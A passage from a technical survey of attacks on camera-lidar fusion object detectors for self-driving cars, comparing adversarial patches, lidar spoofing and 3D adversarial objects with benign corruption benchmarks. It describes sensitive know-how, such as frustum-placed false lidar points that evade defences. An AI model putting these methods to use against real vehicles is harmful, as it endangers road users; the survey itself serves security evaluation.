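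They then tried several defences. They trained AVOD on images with simulated noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. They also tried MaxSSN, a training loss that other researchers had developed to protect fusion networks against noise in a single sensor, with or without a fusion layer called LEL. Finally, they tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. The table shows how often attacks on vehicles still succeeded.

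| Version of AVOD | Hiding a vehicle | Inventing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on corrupted images | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN and LEL | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training on corruptions barely reduced the attacks' success. The methods for single-sensor noise helped somewhat more, mainly against attacks that make the detector report vehicles that aren't there. Adversarial training did the most to keep the detector from missing real vehicles. MaxSSN and adversarial training both lowered accuracy on clean data. Each defence was run only once, on a single detector, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than how well the attacks still work.

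Cheng and colleagues later attacked newer fusion detectors through the camera alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that camera perturbations badly degraded object detection across five designs that combine cameras with radar instead of lidar, while radar perturbations had a smaller effect. Radar gives a coarser picture than lidar, so these detectors probably depend on their cameras more than AVOD does. This result is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden route through the camera than the AVOD result.

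### Attacks through the lidar

An attacker who can tamper only with the lidar can add false points to the scan, but the camera will still show an empty road there. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this mismatch protects fusion detectors. The attacker in the study knows nothing about the network, cannot tamper with the camera, and can inject at most 200 points with a laser, a number that earlier laboratory work had achieved.

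Hallyburton and colleagues started with "naive spoofing", which copies the laser points of a partly hidden car into the scan a few metres ahead of the vehicle. This often fooled detectors that use only lidar. As advocates of redundancy would expect, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the fusion detectors (Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD). A fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable, which they attribute to its many false alarms. Nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data correspond to no real object.

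It stopped doing so when the false points were better placed. An image does not show how far away a car is, so the car's outline could come from a car anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance, called the car's frustum. The frustum attack places false points inside a real car's frustum, in front of the car or behind it. The scan then has a cluster of points in the same direction as the car in the image, but at the wrong distance. The detector may report a second car at the false position, miss the real one, or do both, in which case the car seems to have moved.

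Hallyburton and colleagues simulated the attack on seven detectors, three that use lidar alone and four that fuse it with camera data. For each car that a detector found in the KITTI validation set, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. This gave more than 75 million test cases. They called a car attackable if at least one combination of number and position worked.

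An attacker could create a false object for nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 m away in every detector. Hiding the real car was harder, but possible for about half of the cars at 35 m in all detectors except EPNet. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a car. The smallest number of false points that succeeded averaged below 20 for nearly all detectors. In one example, 20 random points drew Frustum-PointNet's box away from a car that had 238 genuine points.

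The share of attackable cars overstates what an attacker could achieve on the road, because it counts the best combination found afterwards, while a real attacker has to choose in advance. This way of counting accounts for part of the jump from under 5% to nearly 100%. The rest is hard to explain without the camera, because AVOD resisted false points that conflicted with the image but accepted similar points that the image seemed to support, even though the attacker never altered the image.

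The attack also got past the defences that existed then. Some reject objects that break physical rules, and others compare the camera's detections with the lidar's. A cluster inside a real car's frustum has many properties of a genuine object and is consistent with the image. One defence, CARLO, created a new weakness. It discards a detection if many laser points seem to have passed through the object, so an attacker can make it discard a real car by placing points behind the car. This succeeded more than 40% of the time for cars 50 m away.

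The eighth system in the study was Baidu's Apollo, which uses the decision-level design that Yu and colleagues recommend as a fallback. Hallyburton and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator and found that a frustum attack sustained over several moments could mislead its tracking and control. Decision-level fusion still matches objects from separate detectors by position, and the frustum attack makes a false match plausible.

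The physical experiments tested only one of these steps. The team used a real lidar and a spoofing laser to place a stable cluster of false points behind a car and move the cluster nearer or farther at will. They repeated this with the car moving, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the car and the laser in motion.

### One object in both sensors

A solid object near the road reflects laser pulses and appears in camera images, so whoever designs it controls part of both inputs. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to test an assumption behind the case for fusion, that an attacker cannot reach all the sensors at the same time. They optimised the shape of a 3D object so that both the camera and the lidar side of a driving system would miss it, which could lead a vehicle to drive into it. Changing the shape moves the laser returns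 and alters how the surface looks to the camera.

Cao and colleagues printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. They report that it remained effective from different positions and also worked against other fusion algorithms. Their results are stronger evidence about the physical world than the purely digital studies, although recording an object with real sensors is a weaker test than hiding it from a moving car.

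Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, separated the contributions of the two sensors. Their white-box, digital attack placed a virtual object on the roof of a car, with its shape and surface colours optimised so that MMF, a 2019 fusion detector, would miss the car underneath. The same object had to work for every car in a dataset. They used simulation software to add it to the images and lidar scans of KITTI and of XENITH, a larger set of recordings from North American cities.

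In some runs, Tu and colleagues optimised the object against only the image part of the network or only the lidar part. The object still appeared in both sensors' data, so these were not strictly single-sensor attacks. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that MMF missed. For comparison, the last row gives the result for a lidar-only detector.

| Detector and object | KITTI | XENITH |
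|---|---|---|
| MMF, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| MMF, optimised against lidar part | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| MMF, optimised against image part | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| MMF, optimised against both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| Lidar-only detector, optimised against lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |

An object aimed at the lidar part was hardly more effective than a random one, while an object aimed at the image part did nearly all the damage on XENITH and most of it on KITTI. Adding a camera therefore made detection more robust to attacks through the lidar but exposed it to attacks through the image. Tu and colleagues conclude that image input makes a detector more vulnerable overall. The XENITH results support this, at 43% against 24%, but on KITTI the two detectors performed about equally badly.

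The object also caused false detections far away from the car that carried it. MMF fuses the sensors by assigning image features to positions in 3D, and a distant laser point can receive features from a pixel that belongs to the object. These strong features then dominate, and the network detects something at the distant point. The frustum attack exploits the same weakness from the lidar side, because the image does not show how far away its contents are. Small timing errors make the problem worse, because the lidar rotates continuously while the camera captures its image in an instant.

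On XENITH, adversarial training combined with a filter that cleans up image features cut the share of missed cars from 43% to 4%, but it cut the share of attacks that caused a false detection only from 12% to 8%. Average precision on clean data fell slightly, from 84.6 to 84.0. Tu and colleagues suggest that the remaining false detections come partly from wrong matches between pixels and laser points, which training against one kind of object does not correct.

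### Newer detectors and past frames

Since 2021, many detectors have begun to combine current data with data from previous moments, and an object that stays on the road will appear in both. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an attack for this setting and tested it on two fusion detectors, BEVFusion-MIT and DeepInteraction, and on BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The attack is white-box and digital. A traffic cone is inserted into nuScenes recordings 6.5 m ahead of the car, and the attacker may change its colours and shift parts of its surface by up to 10 cm.

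Cui and colleagues represent the cone as about 16,000 small flat discs, each with a position, direction, colour and opacity. They compute both the camera image and the laser returns from this one model, so the image and the scan always show the same cone. Because BEVFusion-MIT reads the current scan together with nine earlier ones, the software calculates the laser returns separately for the car's position at each scan.

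An unaltered cone scored 0.44 when it appeared in all ten scans and 0.33 when the software inserted it into the current scan alone, because the other nine showed an empty road. The optimised cone scored about the same in both set-ups, so testing with the current scan alone would have measured only half of the attack's effect.

To see which sensor mattered, Cui and colleagues gave the detectors the altered cone in one sensor's data and the original cone in the other's. A cone's score is the detector's highest confidence in a cone within 1 m of the true position, and the cone counts as hidden when its score is below 0.3.

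| Altered data | BEVFusion-MIT: score | BEVFusion-MIT: hidden | DeepInteraction: score | DeepInteraction: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Camera | 0.37 | 44 of 180 | 0.05 | 181 of 181 |
| Lidar | 0.24 | 116 of 180 | 0.37 | 51 of 181 |
| Both | 0.18 | 148 of 180 | 0.02 | 181 of 181 |

When only the image changed, DeepInteraction missed the cone every time, although the laser scan still contained an ordinary cone. BEVFusion-MIT depended more on the lidar, and the combined attack hid clearly more cones from it than an attack on either sensor alone. Tu and colleagues' finding that images cause most failures therefore does not hold for every detector. Which sensor is weaker depends on the network, and probably also on the object, since a cone returns few laser points.

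The single-sensor rows are more a diagnostic test than a realistic attack, because no real cone would have one shape for the camera and another for the lidar. Cui and colleagues also did not re-optimise the cone for each row, so an attacker who targeted one sensor might do better than the table suggests.

In a control test, random recolouring of the cone did not lower the scores, although the changes were as visible as the optimised ones by a standard measure of image similarity. The scores were 0.45 for BEVFusion-MIT and 0.56 for DeepInteraction, slightly above those for the unaltered cone. Optimised colours of the same visibility lowered them to 0.37 and 0.03.

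The study also adapted the attack of Cao and colleagues to the newer detectors. The adapted attack hid 73% of the cones from DeepInteraction but only 3% from BEVFusion-MIT. The original attack optimised a shape for each scene, whereas the adaptation used one shape for all scenes, so the 3% figure does not show that BEVFusion-MIT would resist the original. The results do show that an attack's success against some fusion detectors is weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

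*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on one sensor and on both in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers put a patch on the back of vehicles to mislead the camera and an odd-shaped object on top to mislead the lidar. When they attacked only the cameras, DAL, a 2024 fusion detector, still reached an mAP of 20 for cars and 13 for pedestrians. When they attacked both sensors, both scores fell to zero. The paper gives no score for DAL without an attack, so it is unknown how much the camera attack alone lowered its scores.

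Two detectors without lidar showed a similar pattern over time. BEVDet, which uses only the current frame, saw its score for cars fall from 22 to zero under a camera attack. BEVDet4D, which also keeps features from the previous frame, scored 15 when the attack covered only the latest frame and zero when it covered every frame. Cui and colleagues found a smaller effect in BEVFormer. The same altered image hid the cone in 71% of cases when earlier frames showed a normal cone and in 86% when they showed the altered one.

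Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack on DAL also works on BEVFusion, apparently BEVFusion-PKU, but they report scores only for BEVFormer. BEVFormer's mAP for cars fell from 24 to 7 under an attack developed on another detector. The paper therefore provides no evidence either way about BEVFusion.

### When the second sensor no longer contradicts the first

If someone alters only the images so that a car disappears, the lidar points still lie where the car is. A detector that weighed the two sensors correctly could find the car, though Park and colleagues showed that AVOD did not. An attack on both sensors removes this disagreement, or at least makes the features from both wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

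The definition of attack loss gives part of the relationship. Suppose that an attacker may choose altered images from a set $A_{\text{cam}}(x)$ and altered scans from a set $A_{\text{lid}}(l)$ that includes the original scan. Being able to change both can never reduce the maximum loss:

$$\max_{x'\in A_{\text{cam}}(x)}\ell\big(f(x',l),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\substack{x'\in A_{\text{cam}}(x)\\ l'\in A_{\text{lid}}(l)}}\ell\big(f(x',l'),y\big)$$

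An attacker who uses a physical object cannot choose the camera and lidar inputs independently. If $\theta$ describes the object's shape and colours, the choice of $\theta$ determines both inputs, $(x_\theta, l_\theta)$, and a shape that misleads the lidar may make the object easier for the camera to recognise. An attack with a real object on both sensors can therefore do less damage than a digital attack on the camera alone. Park and colleagues hid 94% of vehicles by editing images, while the rooftop object of Tu and colleagues hid at most 43%, though on a different detector and with a stricter definition of detection.

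The number of altered sensors also doesn't reliably indicate whether the camera and lidar data still contradict each other. The frustum attack changes only the lidar data, yet the unaltered image fits the false points about as well as the real ones. Naive spoofing also changes only the lidar data, but it mostly fails because the image does not fit the false points. Evidence that the false object is absent protects the detector from naive spoofing, but even an accurate camera provides that evidence only for some positions.

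Objects such as the cone of Cui and colleagues also leave evidence in the data from both sensors. The cone is visible in the image and reflects laser pulses, and a person would probably recognise it in both, but both parts of the network miss it. Better features could in principle recover it. Comparing the two outputs could not, because neither would include the cone. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one object makes both parts fail.

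The bound claim, that an attack on one sensor harms detection no more than losing that sensor would, does not cover attacks on both sensors. The corresponding limit for those attacks would be the loss of both sensors, which is no reassurance because the detector would then have no input.

### How far these tests reach

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles, published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven of these cover attacks on systems that fuse several sensors, and two of those seven concern how a vehicle works out its own position. The other five are the studies by Cao, Tu, Hallyburton and Cheng, each with colleagues, and a 2024 study that uses physical objects to disturb camera, lidar and radar together. Few studies of any kind coordinate an attack across sensors.

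Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the need for synchronised equipment, simulators that model several sensors, or access to commercial systems whose fusion methods are not public. They also blame the assumption that redundancy makes fusion secure. Researchers who fool one sensor often recommend fusion as a defence without checking whether it would have stopped their attack.

Their own demonstration adds little to the evidence on fusion. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian and a matching cluster of laser points into KITTI data, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. They show one representative result, and they name the detector as PointPillars, the lidar-only network that Caesar and colleagues used as a baseline. Unless they modified the network, the laser points alone could account for the detection.

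The 2021 experiments also share few detectors with the corruption benchmarks. They could not have included TransFusion or either BEVFusion detector, which appeared in 2022. The early results show that fusion does not by itself prevent these attacks, but they do not show whether detectors that tolerate more corruption also tolerate more attacks. Cui and colleagues tested two detectors from the benchmarks, but only on a traffic cone. They kept only the 181 of 450 test positions where all three of their detectors initially recognised the cone. BEVFusion-MIT's average score for an unaltered cone was only 0.14 above the threshold, which makes the cone easier to hide than a car would be.

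Most of the attackers had full knowledge of the network. When Tu and colleagues optimised an object on one dataset and used it on the other, its overall success rate, counting missed cars and false detections, fell from 50% to 17% on XENITH and from 35% to 18% on KITTI. The frustum attack is the main one that does not require knowledge of the network, since it needs only the rough position of a car. It exploits camera geometry rather than the network's weights, so protecting the model better would not stop it.

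Studies define attack success differently, so a rate of 80% in one may be a weaker result than 40% in another. Tu and colleagues count a car as missed unless the area shared by a predicted box and the true one is more than 0.7 of their combined area. Cui and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.3, and Hallyburton and colleagues count the best of many attempts.

Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests, and tests of fusion in a complete driving system are rarer still. Yang and colleagues staged a collision in CARLA, but with a planner that accelerates to 16 m/s whenever no object is detected within 20 m. A real vehicle tracks objects over many frames and may ignore a brief gap in detection. Hallyburton and colleagues tested tracking and control with Apollo. They found that false points moving steadily over consecutive frames caused more trouble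 than an isolated error would, because the tracker treated them as a moving car.

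## The same detectors tested under corruption and under attack

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, come closest to a like-for-like test of corruption and attack. They ran seven detectors on the nuScenes validation set with corrupted images and with attacked ones, and scored both the same way. TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT are fusion detectors, and the other five use only cameras. Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion detectors through the camera, on far fewer frames, and added a small test with random noise.

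### Two fusion detectors with altered images

For the benign test, Zhu and colleagues used twelve kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion from a benchmark for image classifiers, each at the third of five severity levels, and left the lidar data intact. They chose detectors with similar numbers of parameters because larger networks tend to be more robust.

Their image attacks differ mainly in how closely the attacker can tailor the change to the input. Three of them put a patch on every object. The least tailored of the three uses one pattern for each category, such as cars, and optimises it over the whole dataset. The next gives each object its own pattern for a whole scene, placing the patch in 3D and projecting it into each camera image so that it looks consistent from frame to frame. The most tailored of the three computes a new pattern for each object in every frame.

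The fourth attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses no patch. It can change every pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. It searches for the most damaging change in ten steps, each following the gradient of the detector's loss.

The table gives the mAP of the two fusion detectors. All patches are the largest size in the study, 10% of the object's box.

| Change to the images | TransFusion | BEVFusion-MIT |
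|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Average of the 12 corruptions | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| Worst corruption (zoom blur) | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| One pattern per category | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| One pattern per object and scene | 58.9 | 49.1 |
| New pattern per object and frame | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Small change to every pixel (PGD) | 28.3 | 7.5 |

TransFusion lost 1.3 points under Gaussian noise, and BEVFusion-MIT lost 5.1. Under attack with patches fitted to each object and frame, they lost 20.7 and 39.4 points. Both detectors therefore contradict the claim that a detector that loses little to benign damage also loses little to attack.

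The corruption test was a fair guide to the damage from the weakest attack, though. A generic patch, with one pattern per category, lowered TransFusion's score by 2.2 points and BEVFusion-MIT's by 7.1, only about half a point more than zoom blur did. The test was a very poor guide to the damage from a fitted patch.

Some of the stronger attacks are hard to carry out because changing every pixel, or using a new patch for every frame, requires access to the camera's data stream. Patches that stay the same for a whole scene are more realistic. They still lower scores by 8.3 and 19.4 points, although the attacker would need to know the model and put a patch on every object.

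The search method also affects the result. Zhu and colleagues ran a simpler attack, FGSM, which takes one large step instead of PGD's ten small ones. With the same limit of 8 per pixel, FGSM left BEVFusion-MIT with an mAP of 50.6, compared with 7.5 for PGD. Some detectors scored slightly better under FGSM when the limit rose from 4 to 8, because one large step can overshoot the most damaging change. A developer who tried only FGSM would conclude that BEVFusion-MIT keeps about three quarters of its accuracy. PGD can also miss the most damaging change, so the true worst case may be lower than 7.5.

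### A patch on the road and a patch on the target

BEVFusion-PKU is a good test of the level claim because its developers presented it as robust to sensor malfunction, and it kept an mAP of 65.1 with only its front camera working. Cheng and colleagues included it among their six detectors.

They first tested how much each sensor matters by randomly corrupting its data. In one test they gave random values to a share of the image pixels, and in another they moved a share of the lidar points to random positions. Noise in the lidar data lowered accuracy much more than noise in the images. They concluded that an attack through the camera would be difficult, because the camera contributes less to the result.

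To find where such an attack might work, they searched for the parts of an image where changes do the most harm. They optimised a pattern over the whole image, together with a mask that controls where the pattern shows, to lower detection scores while keeping the mask small. After 2,000 steps, the mask remained strong only where the pattern was most useful to the attacker. For TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting, these areas lay mostly on vehicles and pedestrians. For both BEVFusion detectors, they covered the whole image, including the road.

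This led to two attacks. For the road attack, Cheng and colleagues simulated a printed 2 by 2.5 m patch lying 7 m in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. They optimised the pattern on the first 245 frames of the scene and tested it on the other 245. For the single-object attack, they put a 1 by 1 m patch on the back of a vehicle driving ahead, covering about a ninth of its rear, and tested it on 130 of 260 frames. The table gives the mAP (0 to 100) with and without the road patch, and the target vehicle's average detection score with and without its own patch.

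| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, road patch | Target score, clean | Target score, patched | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% |

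The road patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by more than half and its average precision on pedestrians from 99.0 to 24.2. BEVFusion-MIT's mAP also fell sharply, while the other four detectors lost almost nothing. The patch on the vehicle worked against all six. Each detector's average score for the target fell below 0.3, the detection threshold, even though the lidar data still showed the target. This patch barely affected the detection of other objects.

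BEVFusion-PKU therefore tolerates camera failure very well but resists a patch on the road very poorly. The random-noise test also wrongly suggested that the camera was the less promising sensor to attack.

These results come from 375 test frames in two scenes, one for each attack. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested the road patch at the same intersection, so the test shows that the patch works on new traffic but doesn't show whether it works in new places. The road patch also has a short range. In a separate test with a larger 3 by 5 m patch, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59 to 71% of its mAP when the patch was 7 to 9 m away, 9% at 9.5 m and almost nothing at 10 m.

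Cheng and colleagues tested the road attack physically with a printed patch. Using a phone on a tripod, they photographed the patch and three volunteers, who stood roughly where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording. They replaced the front camera images in 30 frames with these photographs and kept the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The printed pattern still worked when a real camera photographed it, but no vehicle drove past the patch and no lidar recorded the scene.

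### Whether the order of the detectors carries over

Although attacks do more damage than noise, a noise test might still show which of two detectors is safer under attack. The results of Zhu and colleagues for TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT support this. TransFusion lost less than BEVFusion-MIT under all twelve image corruptions and every image attack.

The detectors rank differently when the attack targets the lidar. Zhu and colleagues also applied PGD to the point cloud, alone and together with the images, at four strengths for each sensor. BEVFusion-MIT withstood attacks on the point cloud better than TransFusion, but it was weaker against attacks on the images and tended to be weaker when both were attacked. They attribute this to BEVFusion-MIT's greater reliance on images. A corruption test can predict the ranking only if it covers the sensor the attacker will use. There is some sign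 that such a test would work here, since TransFusion also did worst of five detectors when Beemelmanns and colleagues removed laser beams.

The detectors rank differently in real darkness than under artificial image damage. On the night scenes in nuScenes, BEVFusion-MIT reached an mAP of 43.9 and TransFusion 39.8. In this study, ranking the two by their night results would wrongly predict that BEVFusion-MIT is more robust to image attacks.

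Cheng and colleagues' attack on a single vehicle also contradicts the order. TransFusion lost 89% of the target's score and BEVFusion-MIT 69%, although the patch was about the same relative size as the largest in the other study. The studies' different metrics may explain part of the disagreement. The mAP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, so a car whose score drops to 0.07 may still count as found if few false boxes score higher, but it would be missed at a fixed threshold of 0.3. The disagreement may also arise because Cheng and colleagues attacked only one vehicle.

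The mismatch is clearer still under the road patch. In the camera-fault tests of Yu and colleagues, BEVFusion-PKU kept 97% of its mAP and PointAugmenting 87%, but under the road patch BEVFusion-PKU lost 57% and PointAugmenting 1%. The ranking of DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-MIT also depends on the attack. Of the two, the road patch harmed only BEVFusion-MIT, whereas patches on the vehicle and the recoloured traffic cone of Cui and colleagues did more harm to DeepInteraction. In these cases robustness to one attack does not predict robustness to another, and a noise test is unlikely to be a better predictor.

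Including the five camera-only detectors of Zhu and colleagues extends the comparison to seven models. The next table shows the share of clean mAP that each detector keeps, averaged over the twelve corruptions and under two of the patch attacks with 5% patches.

| Detector | Clean mAP | 12 corruptions | One pattern per category | New pattern per object and frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 99% | 97% | 83% |
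| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 96% | 94% | 57% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 64% | 54% | 13% |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 62% | 45% | 17% |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 52% | 25% | 13% |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 46% | 12% | 10% |
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 27% | 49% | 28% |

FCOS3D, which processes each camera image separately, is the least tolerant of corruption but keeps the largest share of its mAP of any camera-only detector when the patches fit each object. BEVDepth, which builds a bird's-eye-view map from the images, had a higher mAP than FCOS3D under all twelve corruptions, for example 1.8 against 0.3 with zoom blur and 31.6 against 11.3 with pixelated images. FCOS3D had the higher mAP at every size of fitted patch, from 18.3 against 13.3 at 1% to 3.9 against 1.7 at 10%, and at every size of category-wide patch.

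This reversal is slightly weaker on NDS, where FCOS3D is marginally ahead under Gaussian and impulse noise, but BEVDepth still scores higher under the other ten corruptions. FCOS3D's scores for category-wide patches of 5% and 10% are identical, which looks odd, but the comparison with fitted patches does not depend on them.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from 1 if they are identical, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the five camera-only detectors, the rank correlation between the shares kept under corruption and under attack is −0.1 for fitted patches and 0.4 for category-wide patches. Across all seven detectors, the values rise to 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, mainly because both fusion detectors are far ahead of the camera-only ones in every test.

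Corruption tests therefore show the large difference between the two types of detector, but not the smaller differences within a type, which matter when a developer has already decided to use both sensors. Five detectors are too few to give a reliable correlation, but they do show that changing the detector can greatly improve corruption results while making attacks more damaging.

### Missing lidar points and false ones

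Newer evidence on the ranking claim comes from *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine detectors on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. Eight use only lidar, and one, LoGoNet, also uses cameras. The simulated attacker knows nothing about the detectors and either removes real laser points or adds false ones.

For the removal attack, the software deletes 90 to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, aimed at a vehicle. For the injection attack, it places 100 to 1,000 laser points recorded from a real vehicle in empty space 15 to 20 m ahead of the car. The false vehicle either stays at a fixed distance from the moving car or stands still on the road. Each attack lasts 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds, so that detectors that use earlier frames also receive altered ones.

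The detectors that resisted removal best were generally the most vulnerable to injection. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors on each attack and found that a line with a negative slope explained 87% of the variation between the two rankings. Detectors with higher accuracy on clean data tended to do better against removal and worse against injection.

The removal attack resembles a benign fault because it leaves points missing from the data in a way that does not depend on the detector. If it is a fair stand-in for such a fault, ranking the detectors by their tolerance of missing data gave the wrong order for their tolerance of false data. This fits the behaviour of MoME, which handled an empty lidar scan much better than false points from crosstalk.

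The 87% makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Four of the nine detectors form two pairs that differ mainly in the number of frames they read, so there are fewer than nine independent cases. The study includes no benign corruptions and only one fusion detector, LoGoNet. It therefore cannot show how a camera would affect the relationship, because the effect of fusion cannot be separated from LoGoNet's other differences.

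Other recent work covers parts of the same question. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) applies five lidar attacks and six camera attacks to seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones. Its attacks are corruptions that imitate physical interference with a sensor, so it falls between a corruption benchmark and a search for the worst case. *RESBev* (2026) tests several bird's-eye-view models under both natural corruptions and attacks, but to evaluate an added module that protects against both. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests a different pair of sensors, with eight camera attacks and three radar attacks. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison of Zhu and colleagues on newer camera–lidar detectors such as CMT or MoME.

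### How much the lidar protects against image attacks

The same experiments contain good evidence in favour of fusion. Under the fitted patches of 10%, the five camera-only detectors tested by Zhu and colleagues kept an mAP of 1.1 to 3.9, while BEVFusion-MIT kept 29.1 and TransFusion 46.5. Under category-wide patches of the same size, the camera-only detectors scored between 2.0 and 14.5, and the fusion detectors scored 61.4 and 65.0. The pattern was the same when the attack changed every pixel. At the limit of 8, FGSM lowered the NDS of BEVFormer by 30.6 points and that of BEVFusion-MIT by 10.0.

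With PGD, the difference is smaller but still large. BEVFusion-MIT lost 35.3 points of NDS and fell to 36.1, while BEVFormer lost 44.3 and fell to 3.6. The lidar keeps a fusion detector from failing as completely as a camera-only one.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) similarly concluded that fusion models withstand attacks on one source better than models with a single input channel do. Part of the advantage in these comparisons comes from the choice of baseline. An image attack has no effect on a detector that uses only lidar, so a developer who wants to know whether adding cameras to a lidar system makes it safer needs to compare the fusion model with the lidar-only version, not with a camera-only detector.

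### Whether an attack can cost more than losing the camera

The bound claim is that an attack on one sensor does no more damage than the loss of that sensor. Cheng and colleagues list published scores for versions of five fusion detectors trained with different sensors. The mAP scores for the detectors relevant here are below.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
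| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.4 | 57.6 | 8.8 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 64.9 | 3.0 |
| TransFusion | 68.9 | 65.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 69.2 | 0.7 |

The lidar-only versions are separately trained models. Another possible baseline is the fusion detector with its cameras blanked, which scores lower, at 61.6 for TransFusion and 56.4 for a retrained BEVFusion-MIT. If attacked scores fall below both baselines, the choice between them does not matter.

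Neither detector fell below its baselines under any of the twelve image corruptions of Zhu and colleagues, so the bound held for benign damage to the images. Both scored lowest under zoom blur, BEVFusion-MIT at 61.9 and TransFusion at 65.5, the same as its lidar-only score. The bound also held for BEVFusion-MIT under category-wide patches, where it scored 61.4 at the largest patch size. TransFusion scored 65.0 in that test, half a point below its lidar-only version but well above its score with blank cameras.

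Patches fitted to each object and frame broke the bound even at a size of 2%, where BEVFusion-MIT scored 50.9 mAP and TransFusion 60.5. These scores were below both baselines, though TransFusion's only narrowly. At 5% the detectors scored 39.1 and 55.6, and at 10% they scored 29.1 and 46.5. The 10% patches lowered BEVFusion-MIT's mAP by 39.4 points, more than four times the loss that the table allows. Patches that stayed the same for a whole scene also broke the bound, with scores of 49.1 and 58.9.

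Very small changes to every pixel also lowered the scores. With each change limited to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, PGD reduced BEVFusion-MIT to 30.7 and TransFusion to 48.7. At a limit of 8, BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.5 even with intact lidar data, far below the 33.3 that Cheng and colleagues list for a version trained on cameras alone and tested on unaltered images.

These comparisons combine scores from different versions of the same detectors. On clean data, BEVFusion-MIT scored 68.5 in the version Zhu and colleagues attacked and 66.4 in the version Cheng and colleagues listed. TransFusion scored 67.2 and 68.9, respectively. Differences of one or two points between an attacked score and a baseline therefore mean little, and TransFusion's results for category-wide patches and for fitted patches of 2% are inconclusive. Differences of 10 to 50 points are too large to be explained by these mismatches.

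A mismatch could also make the bound appear to hold when it doesn't. The lidar-only score of 57.6 is low for BEVFusion-MIT, since SB-BEVFusion reached 64.5 from lidar alone with much the same network. A low baseline allows a larger loss before the bound is broken. If the baseline were 64.5, BEVFusion-MIT would break the bound under zoom blur and Gaussian noise, and the claim would fail even for benign damage.

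The bound probably fails for the road patch too, but nobody has measured this directly. The road-patch scores come from one scene and the lidar-only scores from the full nuScenes benchmark. The bound would hold only if BEVFusion-PKU's lidar-only version scored less than half as much as the fusion detector on this scene, and over the full benchmark it scores only 3.0 points lower. A direct test would run both versions, and the fusion detector with its cameras blanked, on the same patched frames.

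## Why tolerance of random noise leaves worst-case errors possible

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an adversarial change to pixel values of at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale harmed BEVFusion-MIT far more than random noise did. Even a detector simple enough to solve by hand behaves this way, so the behavior does not require a special flaw in the network.

### Noise and attack on a linear score

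Suppose a detector scores one object with a weighted sum of the image values, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and reports the object if the score is high enough. The image has $n$ values, three per pixel. Now move every value up or down by $e$, and let a coin flip decide each direction. The effects on the score mostly cancel. Their sum $w \cdot \delta$ has a mean of zero, and because the flips are independent, their variances add up:

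$$\text{Var}(w\cdot\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^2 w_i^2 = e^2\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

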